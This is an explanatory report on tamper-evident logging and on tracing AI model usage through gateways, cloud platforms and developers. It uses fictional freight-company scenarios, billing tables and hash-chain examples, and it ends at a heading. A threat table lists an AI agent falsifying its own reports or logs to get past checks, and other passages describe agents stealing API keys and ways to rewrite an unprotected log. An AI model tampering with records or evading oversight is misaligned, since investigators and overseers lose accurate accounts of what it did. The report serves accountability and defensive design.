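# Tamper-evident logging and attribution of AI model usage and compute across providers

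## The path of a model request and the records it leaves

Tamper-evident logging means keeping records so that a reader can detect if anyone later changes, deletes or reorders an entry. Attribution means tracing an act, or an amount of usage, to whoever is responsible for it. Computer security specialists have used both for decades. They are harder to apply to AI because a single actor can use models and computing power from many companies at once, so finding out what that actor did requires combining records that each company keeps separately, mostly for billing.

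A request can pass through several companies before it reaches a model. In one example, a fictional freight company called Halden pays a fictional software firm called Northlight for an assistant that rebooks delayed shipments. The assistant is an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and can use tools such as email and databases without a person approving each step. One evening a dispatcher at Halden asks it to reroute forty containers. For each step, Northlight's program calls a Claude model, which the company Anthropic develops. The call goes to OpenRouter rather than Anthropic. OpenRouter is a gateway that offers many companies' models through one account, and it passes the call to Amazon Bedrock, the platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models. The route from OpenRouter to Bedrock is real. OpenRouter's *Providers* lists 67 companies, including Bedrock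 and Google's Vertex.

OpenRouter and AWS are both access providers here, meaning companies through which a customer can call a model. AWS is also the compute provider, the company that operates the chips.

### What each company records

Northlight's program identifies itself to OpenRouter with an API key, a long secret string that is sent with every request and works for anyone who has it. The key belongs to an account, which is the provider's record of the customer, with a name and a means of payment. Northlight is in the best position to keep a full record, since it can log the dispatcher's login, the agent's instructions, every tool the agent used and all of the text, but it decides whether to do so. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that has to investigate its chatbot's bad mortgage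 advice, and notes that in many real deployments the facts it would need are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Once a request reaches OpenRouter, Northlight knows only what OpenRouter reports back.

For each answer that a model generates, OpenRouter stores the app that made the request, the number of tokens, the price, the provider that served it, and the provider's own identifier for the job. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes, and most model bills count them. An investigator would want the provider's identifier most, because it should lead to the matching entry in the provider's records. OpenRouter keeps the text of prompts and responses only if the customer opts in, except for suspected child abuse material and on some endpoints where OpenRouter or the provider may keep the text to prevent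 abuse.

The request loses its link to the dispatcher at this hop unless Northlight adds an identifier. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes an optional field in which a customer can put any string to represent an end user. If a provider wants a user identity, OpenRouter computes a hash, a short fingerprint of data that includes the string, and sends the hash upstream instead of the string. If Northlight leaves the field empty, all its requests carry the same account-level identity. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar field at another gateway, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that customers send such identifiers.

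OpenRouter also decides which company handles each request. According to its *Uptime Optimization*, it uses live measurements of response times, errors and availability, so two steps of the same rebooking job can go to different companies.

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows that the standard event for a call contains an account number, an access key, a user name, an IP address, the model and the time. In the Halden case, the identity fields would all describe OpenRouter, because OpenRouter is AWS's customer. The exception is a "bring your own key" arrangement, in which Northlight would give OpenRouter one of Northlight's own AWS credentials to use. When an answer arrives as a stream, AWS cannot count the tokens until the stream ends, so it writes a second event with the totals (18,694 tokens in and 356 out in its sample). Counting both events as calls will overstate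 the usage.

AWS also offers a fuller log that includes prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log is off by default and is stored in the customer's own account. The customer here is OpenRouter, so the most detailed cloud-side transcript of Halden's job, if one exists, is in storage that OpenRouter controls.

Anthropic sees none of this. AWS's *Data protection* states that model developers have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models, and so cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. AWS keeps some of the text but gives none of it to the developers. Its *Data retention* lists a retention period of up to 30 days for prompts and answers to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and none for Claude Opus 4.8. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon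 Bedrock abuse detection*. Vercel lists Anthropic models on Bedrock among those that receive its end-user identifier, but if AWS's description is right, the identifier presumably reaches the copy of the model that AWS runs and not Anthropic.

The model runs on AI chips, which compute providers usually bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip reserved or active for one hour. Engineers measure the amount of calculation separately, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip that can do at most 10^15 FLOP per second could do 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. Real workloads never reach the maximum, and the share they reach is called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chip would do 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour. A reserved chip that sits idle for the hour does none, but can cost the customer just as much.

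AWS runs its own chips, but many AI companies rent theirs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied how much a company that rents out chips can know about its customers' work. The company has billing data and basic technical measurements of its hardware, which they judge are probably enough to distinguish training a model from running one and to estimate how much compute a customer used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot check what went into a training run or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. It also could not connect any of its chip-hours to a dispatcher and forty containers.

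A request can also pass through companies that the customer has never heard of. In 2026, security researcher HD Moore sent AI services nearly two million requests containing unique fake credentials and links. He sent each secret once, to one provider, so any later use of it identified the route on which it leaked. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, relaying a report in Ars Technica, says that some US hosting companies were reselling a Chinese laboratory's models, and that requests sent through them led to the same visits to the secret links as other requests to that laboratory's models. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names AtlasCloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter as intermediaries through which data reached the Chinese company MiniMax. These are second-hand accounts of one researcher's findings, and a leak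 on a route does not show who on that route was at fault.

### Four levels of attribution

Suppose that halfway through the job the agent emails false cargo weights to a customs broker. In this case, the answer to "Who did it?" is different at each of the four levels.

The credential is an API key that Jonas, a developer at Northlight, created for testing before he left the firm. An investigator who stops there will blame Jonas. The account is Northlight's account at OpenRouter. The organisation for which the work was done is Halden, and the person is its dispatcher. The agent is one of forty copies of the rebooking assistant that Northlight's program started that evening, each in its own container. At AWS, both the credential and the account are OpenRouter's. Each company can confidently trace a request only to the party that sent it directly.

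Ordinary logs are worst at attributing actions to agents. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent uses a person's credential, every later log will show that person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways in which an organisation can know which agent was at fault and still fail to find anyone accountable for it: several people may share the account the agent runs under, the agent may serve many people while nobody logs whose task was whose, or the identity system may not link agents to owners.

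The usual remedy is a credential that names both the person who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes this and notes that JSON Web Tokens, a common format for such credentials, already have a field for the agent's name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for much the same, but adds that an agent must not be able to pass its credential to anyone else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that mature standards can close these gaps today. That seems right within one organisation, but it is less clear for the Halden chain, where both names would have to pass through a gateway that forwards, at most, a hash of an optional string.

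The customs broker has less evidence than any company in the chain, only an email and perhaps a source address. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this an attribution gap: the party on the receiving end sees the actions, the model vendor holds the account-linked logs, and the vendor has no efficient way to find the relevant session from an outside complaint. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face and OpenAI separately found their own halves of the evidence.

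### Unaltered, complete and truthful

An investigator who had every company's records would still need to know how far to trust them. If a log is tamper-evident, she can tell whether anyone has changed, deleted or reordered its entries since they were recorded. Such a log is not tamper-proof, because an administrator can still overwrite the file, and the change is discovered only if somebody checks. One common design, a hash chain, stores a fingerprint of each entry in the next, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. The terms are easily confused. Ojewale and colleagues list immutability among the properties of a good audit trail and define it as tamper-evident or read-only, although read-only storage tries to prevent changes and tamper evidence only exposes them.

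They rightly list coverage as a separate property. A log is complete if every event within its scope has an entry, and it can be incomplete even if no one has altered it. AWS says its fuller log does not capture calls that arrive through a second Bedrock endpoint. Fastly's *Monitoring AI usage with AI Runtime Control* notes that the company's gateway records only the requests that pass through it. A usage chart can therefore look healthy even when some requests have bypassed the gateway. LiteLLM, another gateway, warns users that a successful model response does not confirm that the accounting has tracked the customer. At a free-tier limit, a request can succeed without appearing in the accounting records.

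A third concern is whether the records are true. Bedrock automatically fills in every field of AWS's fuller log except a set of tags, which the caller supplies. If the caller falsely tags Halden's job as internal testing, AWS will store the tag unchanged. Adding a hash chain would not help, because it would only preserve the false tag.

### Who might want a record to be wrong

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* says the basic weakness of conventional audit logs is that the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays them. When a request passes through a chain of companies, that party changes from one company to the next. It is useful to distinguish six kinds of party that could falsify records, because they have access to different ones.

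| Who | Possible motive | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Hide misuse, dispute a bill | Its own application logs, the tags and user strings it sends, and cloud logs that go to its own storage; not the provider's billing records |
| Provider | Overcharge, hide a breach or the use of a cheaper model | Everything it records itself, including what it shows to customers; not the logs that customers and other companies keep |
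| Insider at either company | Cover up private use or the sale of access | Whatever the person's permissions cover, possibly including the key that signs the log |
| Intruder | Use models at someone else's expense or in someone else's name | With a stolen API key, new entries under the victim's name; with deeper access, stored logs too |
| Customer and provider together | Conceal a banned customer or a training run they ought to report | Both copies of the transaction, which can agree and both be false; not records at a third company, such as a separate chip host |
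| The AI agent being recorded | Get past a check that an accurate record would trigger | Its own reports of what it did, the tags on its requests, and any log that its tools or credentials can write to |

Customers can often prevent a record more easily than they can remove one. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) describes a header that lets the caller turn off storage of the text for a single request, while the gateway still logs token counts and cost. OpenRouter does not let customers delete their activity logs.

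An intruder with a stolen API key can cause usage to be attributed to the wrong organisation without altering the log. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that in 2026 attackers took a key from an exposed app belonging to a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR said the traffic was hard to tell from its own researchers' heavy use. The model developer's records may well have been complete and unaltered, with the right key and account on every line, and would still have led a reader to the wrong organisation. AI agents now steal keys too. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon uncovered, in which agents pooled stolen keys to pay for the model calls that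 found more keys.

An insider or intruder who obtains the signing key is more dangerous to the log itself. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a hash-linked log in which the organisation signs each entry, so that an agent cannot later deny an action the log contains. This guarantee fails if someone steals the organisation's key, because the thief can then sign false entries that pass every signature check. The organisation can also sign false entries, since it holds the key.

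Collusion between customer and provider may not require a conspiracy, because the two parties whose records should check each other can be one company or close partners. Heim and colleagues observe that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do.

What the agent can access depends almost entirely on how its operator set it up. An agent can destroy a log without any intention to deceive, for example by deleting old files to free disk space. If it runs on the same machine as the log and under an administrator's credential, it can do anything to the log that the administrator can, and the remaining entries will carry the administrator's name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations never to run agents on the credentials of the people the agents work for.

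## What billing records leave out and what safety attribution needs

Most of the records in the Halden chain exist so that one company can bill another. A billing record is a usage entry that a company keeps to calculate what a customer owes. An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that lets someone establish later what happened. Both need times, accounts and quantities, but even a detailed, accurate bill can contain almost no useful information for an investigator, because very different kinds of usage can cost the same.

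### What providers report to their customers

OpenAI's *Usage* describes the usage figures that the company gives to organisations using its models. A customer chooses a period and gets totals for each interval within it, which OpenAI calls a bucket. For text models, each bucket contains the number of requests, input tokens, output tokens, and input tokens that came from a cache. (Providers can store the processed form of a long text that a customer sends repeatedly, and charge less for reusing it.) The customer can split the totals by project, user, API key or model, but not by individual request, and there is no separate field for the customer's own end users. OpenAI reports web searches, file searches and code sessions separately. The code session report contains only the number of sessions and the project, so it does not show which key or user ran the code.

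Anthropic's figures are similar. Its *Get Messages Usage Report* gives totals by day, hour or minute but doesn't count requests, so 10,000 output tokens in one minute could be a single long answer or a hundred short ones. Web search is the only tool it counts. The user account field is empty unless the request came through a user login, and the API key field is empty if someone used Anthropic's web console. Both are also empty if the customer hasn't asked for totals split by account or key, so a blank field alone doesn't show why the information is missing.

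Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* provides cost figures only by the day. Charges for running code appear only in the cost report, and Priority Tier, a class of reserved capacity, appears only in the usage report, so a customer needs both to list everything it bought.

AWS can now include the caller in its billing data. According to AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation*, customers who turn the feature on get a column listing the "IAM principal", the user or role within their AWS account that made each Bedrock call. AWS says that teams sharing an account previously saw their Bedrock costs as a single line. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced the feature on 9 April, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint* (2026) announced its extension to a second endpoint on 11 August. In the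 four months between, customers could not identify callers in their billing data if the calls went through the second endpoint.

Billing data also has a common format. FinOps is the industry's name for managing cloud spending, and FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), known as FOCUS, defines a shared set of columns for bills. FinOps Foundation reports that the FOCUS steering committee ratified version 1.4 on 4 June 2026. A typical row contains the account that receives the invoice, a sub-account, the period of the charge, the resource, the quantity, the cost, and any tags the customer has added. FOCUS can also distinguish between the company that sold a service, the one that hosted it, and the one that sent the invoice, which would help an investigator follow a request through resellers. A FOCUS representative told SiliconANGLE (2026) that having the same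 column names and definitions across all providers is valuable. No equivalent format for safety records is as widely used.

FOCUS is unlikely to become a standard for safety attribution without a deliberate effort. Its design principles require every column to have a use case, and the use cases come from cost management. Version 1.5, which TechTarget reports is due in December 2026, will cover the economics of tokens. The Linux Foundation (2026) also plans to have token cost data added to FOCUS to measure AI's costs and returns. A company could put safety fields in the custom columns that FOCUS permits, but there is no obvious row for a request with no charge.

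The table compares these sources with what an investigator would want to know.

| What an investigator needs | OpenAI usage reports | Anthropic usage report | FOCUS 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor, not only the payer | API key, project and user ID; no field for the customer's end users | API key, workspace, user account or service account, some of them often blank | Billing account, sub-account and the customer's tags |
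| Single events | Totals per bucket, with a request count | Totals by minute, hour or day, with no request count | Charges per period, down to a single resource |
| Exact model version and safeguards | Model name; nothing on safeguards | Model name, region and speed; nothing on safeguards | Service and resource names; safeguards are not among its supported features |
| Tool calls | Separate totals for web search, file search and code sessions | Web searches only | A quantity, if the seller charges for the tool |
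| Delegation between agents | No field | No field | Can split a shared cost, but not show who delegated a task |
| Refused and failed requests | No separate count | No separate count | Covers credits and corrections, not refusals |
| Unbilled internal use | Covers the customer's organisation, not OpenAI's own use | Covers the customer's organisation, not Anthropic's own use | Possible if a company's internal platform produces FOCUS data |

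These are reports to customers. The providers' internal records must be more detailed, because a provider has to count the tokens in each request before it can add them up. An investigator with a legal order might get those records, but a customer, or another provider further along the chain, usually has only the totals.

OpenAI also offers a separate audit log, but the events it gives as examples are administrative, such as creating, updating or deleting an API key. The log could help an investigator find out when someone created a key, but it would not show what anyone then did with it. In its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, lists logs of individual model use among the evidence an auditor should collect. It also says this evidence should remain traceable between model versions,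 training data and deployed systems.

### Refusals and substituted models

A refused request often interests investigators more than an answered one because it may be the first visible sign that someone is trying to misuse a model. The bill may show no trace of it, depending on the provider's pricing policy.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers, automated checks that can block a request. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* told customers that they would pay nothing for a refusal that came before any output. By October, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* said that the company charges for these early refusals if the classifier for biology, distillation (using a model's outputs to train another) or frontier model development blocked the request. It says that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on Anthropic's safeguards, and that false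 alarms are least common in these categories. Early refusals in any other category, including cybersecurity, are still free. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for the output so far.

A researcher who used charges to estimate how often people attempted something dangerous would therefore see a jump between June and October even if nobody's behaviour had changed. She would also miss every cyber request that a classifier blocked before the answer began.

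When a request is refused, the response returned to the customer's program includes a stop reason, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and token counts. AWS shows the same fields in a refusal returned through Bedrock. Anthropic notes that the stop reason is the same whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined, but the category identifies the classifier. If the customer's program discards the response, the customer is left with usage totals that have no separate field for refusals.

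Refusals also affect which model answers. If Fable 5 declines a request, a customer can have it passed to a second model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The response then lists each attempt with its model and token counts. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic's system may send requests in that conversation directly to the second model. Those responses name the model that answered but lack the marker that shows a handover between models. An event record therefore needs both the requested model and the one that answered.

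Even an exact model name does not identify the safeguards in use. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. Until then, Anthropic could have screened a biology question with the new classifier while Bedrock screened the same question to the same model with an older one. If only one of them let the question through, the usage reports would not show why.

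### Who looks for a missing record

Both the customer and the provider have a reason to check a bill, because the customer loses money if the charge is too high and the provider loses money if it is too low. FOCUS supports this checking with features for matching usage to invoice lines and for comparing the price a customer paid with the list price and the contract price. Anthropic names matching a customer's internal records with Anthropic's billing as one purpose of its usage data. The checking is still far from perfect, since a customer will have trouble noticing inflated token counts without a special audit.

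A safety record can be missing without the provider or the customer losing money. If a customer's agent breaks into a stranger's server, the customer may prefer that no record exists. The provider saves the cost of keeping one and avoids questions about its safeguards, and perhaps a duty to report the incident. The server's owner needs the record most, but is not a party to the contract and has no invoice to compare it with. The record will be missing if neither company asks for the field when the log is designed, even if they never collude or delete anything.

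Providers and customers do have reasons beyond billing accuracy to keep detailed logs. Providers want to catch people who steal access or attack their safeguards, and Anthropic uses billing as a defence by charging for some refusals. Honest customers have good reason to want logs that could help them find a stolen key or clear their name. But these motives mostly produce records of events that somebody already suspects or expects to need. They give less protection against gaps in the records that embarrass both provider and customer, and a customer has no financial reason to report a free call missing from its statement.

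### One hour on one account

Suppose Northlight stops using OpenRouter and buys directly from Corbel, a fictional model developer whose prices and billing rules resemble real ones. Corbel charges $3 per million ordinary input tokens, $0.30 per million input tokens read from its cache, and $15 per million output tokens. It doesn't charge for cyber requests that it refuses before producing any output, and it leaves free usage off its bills.

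Northlight has two API keys. One is a reseller key that carries the traffic of 400 dispatchers at twelve freight companies, Halden among them. The other is a staging key for testing. Between 14:00 and 15:00, the account has this traffic:

| What happened | Key | Requests | Ordinary input | Cached input | Output | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 dispatchers use the assistant | Reseller | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 0 | 600,000 | $21.00 |
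| One dispatcher asks how to break into a customs broker's server, and a classifier refuses | Reseller | 1 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| A Northlight developer asks about a long shipping manual, most of which is in the cache | Staging | 1 | 2,000 | 48,000 | 500 | $0.028 |
| An intruder with the stolen staging key has the model write fraudulent emails | Staging | 1 | 8,000 | 0 | 4,000 | $0.084 |
| Corbel's staff test an unreleased model on Northlight's tasks, free of charge | Staging | 300 | 600,000 | 0 | 150,000 | $0 |

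The bill for the hour, split by key, has two lines:

| Key | Ordinary input | Cached input | Output | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | 4,000,000 | 0 | 600,000 | $21.00 |
| Staging | 10,000 | 48,000 | 4,500 | $0.11 |
| **Total** | **4,010,000** | **48,000** | **604,500** | **$21.11** |

The arithmetic is right and Northlight owes $21.11. Its finance department could check every figure against the price list and find no error.

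The bill shows only totals for the 400 dispatchers. They made five requests each on average, but the bill would be the same if 399 of them had made one request each and the last had run a script that made 1,601, as long as the token totals matched. The bill also doesn't show that the users work for twelve different companies.

The intruder's call accounts for three-quarters of the staging line's charge, which is still only eight cents. Totals by the minute would help if the developer and the intruder called in different minutes, because an investigator would then see two separate bursts of usage, but both would be under the staging key. To tell the two people apart, she would need other information, such as the address each call came from or a login that the intruder did not have.

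The refused request left no trace, although it may be the event that matters most. Charging for it would not help much, because the bill would still not show that Corbel had refused anything. If the question had been about biology and Corbel had followed Anthropic's October policy, Northlight would have paid about a third of a cent, and 1,200 tokens would have been added to the four million on the reseller line.

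The bill also omits Corbel's own test, although the test used about 14 per cent of the hour's tokens. An investigator might care more about it than about ordinary traffic, since staff may test a model before its safeguards are finished. The cached request does appear, as 48,000 discounted tokens, but the bill does not identify the manual or the earlier request that put it in the cache. If Northlight still used a gateway with its own cache of whole answers, a repeated question might never reach Corbel and so would not appear on the bill.

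The account made 2,303 requests in total, but the bill covers only 2,002 of them. The bill contains no request count that would reveal the other 301.

### How spend tools assign usage to users

Companies that cannot tell which employees incurred their AI costs have created a market for tools that track usage by employee. Most of these tools run at a gateway inside or near the customer's network, where they have access to more information than the provider does.

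Cloudflare's *User Insights* describes a dashboard that divides spending among users in two ways. The customer's program can attach a user identifier to each request, or the customer can put the gateway behind Cloudflare's login service, which checks who the user is. The dashboard groups all requests that have neither under a single anonymous identifier, so without identifiers on the traffic, Northlight's 400 dispatchers would appear as one user. The dashboard also reports "identity coverage", the share of requests that it could assign to an identified user. An investigator should check that figure first, because a chart of spending per person may cover only a small part of the traffic.

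The dashboard counts some events that the providers' usage reports do not separate out, including requests that returned an error and requests that the gateway answered from its cache. It also flags unusual sessions, but does not block them. It flags a session only if the cost is more than twice the user's own 95th percentile over the previous 30 days and also above the 99th percentile for the whole organisation. If those percentiles were $1 and $6, a session would have to cost more than $6 to be flagged, so the dashboard would miss the eight-cent call with the stolen key. The thresholds make sense for finding surprising costs, but a harmful request can cost very little.

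SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026) reports that the gateway, launched in August 2026, checks the user and the device against a company's existing login system before a request reaches a model provider, and writes the verified identity into the request log. Employees then no longer need to share API keys. Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the freight company Flexport, said that shared keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service."

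This is an improvement within one company, but it helps less with a reseller, whose end users are mostly other companies' employees and may not be in the reseller's login system. The identity is also recorded in the customer's gateway log, which the customer controls. When a program logs in instead of a person, the verified identity is the program's and may not distinguish among its forty agents.

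Other tools identify the credential but not who used it. Fastly assigns usage to virtual keys, which a gateway issues so that users don't need the model provider's own key. Giving each team a separate virtual key is much better than sharing one, but a thief can still use a stolen virtual key. AWS's billing feature can carry tags from the customer's login system. AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, calls these tags tamper-resistant because they come inside a cryptographically signed login token. Like a hash chain, the signature makes later changes detectable but doesn't show that the tag was correct in the first place.

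### A minimum event record

A safety log needs one entry for every attempt to use a model, whether or not anyone pays for it. The table below lists a proposed minimum set of fields, based on the gaps above. The last column shows how much of each field today's billing and usage systems already provide.

| Field | Reason for keeping it | Already in billing or usage data? |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID, and the ID that the next company assigned | Lets an investigator match one company's entry with another's | Rarely in usage reports, though gateways and API responses often have them |
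| Start and end time | Puts events in order and connects them with what a victim saw | Yes, but rounded to a minute, hour or day |
| Account and credential ID (never the secret key itself) | Shows who owes the money and which key to disable | Yes |
| Actor, and how the company established the identity | Separates a checked login from a name the caller typed in, or from no identity at all | Partly, through AWS's caller column or an identity-aware gateway |
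| Agent instance, and who gave it the task | Distinguishes forty copies of one agent and leads back to a person | No |
| Model requested and exact version that answered | Catches substitutions after a refusal or by a gateway | Model name only |
| Safeguards in force, with versions | Shows whether a classifier was old, absent or switched off | No |
| Outcome: answered, refused, failed or cut off, with the category of any refusal | Keeps failed attempts, which may be the first sign of misuse | Not in the providers' usage reports; some gateways count errors |
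| Tool calls, with the target and the result | Connects a model's output with an action such as sending an email | Counts only, mostly for tools the provider itself runs |
| Tokens by type, including cached tokens | Shows the scale of the use and allows a check against the bill | Yes |
| Charge status: paid, free, credited or internal | Stops unpaid use from dropping out of the record | The charge, but not the reason a call was free |
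| Fingerprint of the prompt and answer | Lets someone who has the text show that it belongs to this event | No |

No single company can fill in every field. Corbel knows the model version, the safeguards and the outcome, but only Northlight knows which dispatcher gave which agent the task. Corbel also sees only part of many tool calls. When Northlight's program sends an email for the agent, Corbel sees the model's request and whatever result the program reports, but cannot see whether the email was sent. The event ID comes first in the list so that an investigator can match the companies' records.

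With these records, the invented hour would have 2,303 entries for model requests. The refused request would have its own entry, with the category "cyber" and an identifier for one dispatcher. Corbel's test would appear as internal use of an unreleased version. The stolen call would still be the hardest case, because its entry would show the staging key and a careless reader would still blame Northlight's developer. But the actor field would show that nobody had logged in and that the key was the only evidence of identity, so an investigator would have reason to keep looking.

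Storage cost is a weak reason to leave out the short fields. If each record takes up one kilobyte, a reasonable assumption, Northlight's hour would need about 2.3 megabytes. The full text of the prompts and answers would need about 22 megabytes, at around four characters per token. A provider with a billion requests a day would add a terabyte of records daily, and at two cents per gigabyte per month it would pay about $20 a month to store each day's worth. The larger expenses are likely to be engineering, securing the stored data and paying staff to answer questions about it, and these would weigh most on a small reseller. However, billing systems already record time, account, credential, model and tokens, so a company would be extending a system it has to run anyway.

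Privacy is the more serious objection. Even without text, a log of who used which model, when and through which tools can reveal a great deal about a person's work. The refusal category is especially sensitive. Anthropic warns that useful life sciences research and ordinary cybersecurity work can trigger its classifiers, and that a block can come from text the user never typed, such as a file or search result. A virologist could accumulate many "bio" refusals by doing her job. A refusal should therefore be a reason to look further but never proof of intent. The record should also include whether the trigger came from the user or from something the model read, where the provider can tell.

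Some of the privacy loss is avoidable. Fastly's session log keeps the complete message and response beside the virtual key, which helps investigators but also exposes the text to anyone who breaks into the log. Storing a fingerprint of the text instead would reveal much less. An outsider could still fingerprint thousands of likely prompts and look for a match, so the company should mix a secret value into the calculation. Northlight could likewise send Corbel a random identifier for each dispatcher and keep the list of names itself. Corbel could then see that one person was behind a series of refused requests without learning who it was. However, an investigator would need Northlight's cooperation to get the name, and Northlight might have lost the list or have reasons not to hand it over.

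## Making one provider's log tamper-evident

A detailed event record is of little use to an investigator if someone at the provider can later edit it without being detected. The usual methods of detecting such edits all use hashes, and they differ mainly in whether they expose tampering by an intruder, an employee or the provider itself.

### A hash chain of four records

Take four of the requests that Corbel received from Northlight's account in the hour that cost Northlight $21.11, reduced to a few fields:

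| Entry | Time | Key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Reseller | Answered |
| 2 | 14:17 | Reseller | Refused, category "cyber" |
| 3 | 14:31 | Staging | Answered |
| 4 | 14:44 | Staging | Answered |

Corbel's logging program stores each record with its position in the log, the hash of the entry before it, and a hash of its own. If rᵢ is the record at position i and H is the hash function, the entry's own hash is

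hᵢ = H(i, rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value for h₀, which is the word "GENESIS" in the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues. Because each hash goes into the next one, h₄ depends on all four records.

A verifier reads the log from the first entry and makes two checks on each entry. The content check recomputes the hash from the position, the record and the stored predecessor hash, and compares the result with the hash in the entry. The link check compares the stored predecessor hash with the hash in the previous entry. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that makes both checks.

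Now suppose a Corbel employee wants to hide the refusal, and changes "refused" in record 2 to "answered". What the verifier finds depends on how much of the chain he rewrites:

| What he has rewritten | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 only | Content check fails | Passes | Passes |
| Also entry 2's hash | Passes | Link check fails | Passes |
| Also entry 3's copy of that hash | Passes | Content check fails | Passes |
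| Also entry 3's own hash | Passes | Passes | Link check fails |
| Everything to the end of the log | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last row shows the weakness of a plain hash chain. The hash function is public and the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain. Nakrani's library adds an entry in 22 to 39 microseconds, so the employee could rebuild a million entries in under a minute.

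He cannot change a hash that has already left the company. If Corbel had sent h₄ to Northlight at 14:45, the rebuilt chain would end in a different value and Northlight could show the mismatch. A copy of h₂ or h₃ would also have exposed the change, but a copy of h₁ would not, because the first entry is still the same. An outside copy of a hash protects only the entries up to that hash, so Corbel has to keep sending out new ones.

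A verifier also can't tell from a plain chain alone whether entries are missing from the end. If the employee deletes entry 4, the other three still pass both checks. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but verifiers can rule out truncation only if they already know the last hash or the number of entries. Nakrani ran 2,000 random trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, and the checks detected every change. As Nakrani says, this follows from the design, so the trials mostly test the code. Nakrani's explanation for deletions is that the following entry no longer fits, which doesn't cover deleting the last entry because nothing follows it.

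### Forward-secure logging

Sending hashes elsewhere requires someone to receive them. Forward-secure logging protects entries written before an intruder breaks in, even if nobody outside has seen them. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee gave the first formal definition of this property. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and is meant for machines that an attacker might capture.

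The method relies on a keyed hash, also called a MAC, which nobody can compute without a secret key. In simplified form, the logging machine starts with a key k₁, and a trusted verifier keeps a copy somewhere else. For each entry, the machine does three things:

1. It computes a tag for the entry, tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, entry i), and stores the tag in the log.
2. It computes the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).
3. It erases kᵢ.

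Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the current key does not reveal the earlier ones. The verifier has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

If an intruder takes over Corbel's logging machine at 14:40, she finds k₄. She can compute every later key from it, so she can forge any entry from 4 onwards. She cannot change entry 2, because she would need k₂ to make a valid tag. She cannot delete entry 2 and move the later entries up, because their tags would not match the keys for their new positions. She could delete entry 3 and stop logging, which would look as if the machine had logged nothing after 14:17. But she couldn't continue the log from there, because the next tag would need k₃.

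Schneier and Kelsey's method also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries, which would matter a great deal for a log that contains prompts.

The protection depends on the machine erasing each key, including any copy in a backup. The verifier also has to be trustworthy, because anyone who holds k₁ can forge the whole log. If Corbel gave k₁ to Northlight, Northlight could fabricate Corbel's entries. Versions based on public-key signatures let anyone check the log without being able to forge it, but they need more computation.

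Forward security does little against Corbel itself. Nothing forces Corbel to erase k₂, and a company that keeps a copy of k₁ can rewrite its log whenever it wants. The method suits an honest provider that worries about a future break-in, or about an employee who never had the first key. A customer or regulator who doubts the provider needs a scheme like the one Crosby and Wallach presented in 2009 in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the first entry, and require it to keep proving to outsiders that it has not rewritten the log.

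### Merkle trees and signed checkpoints

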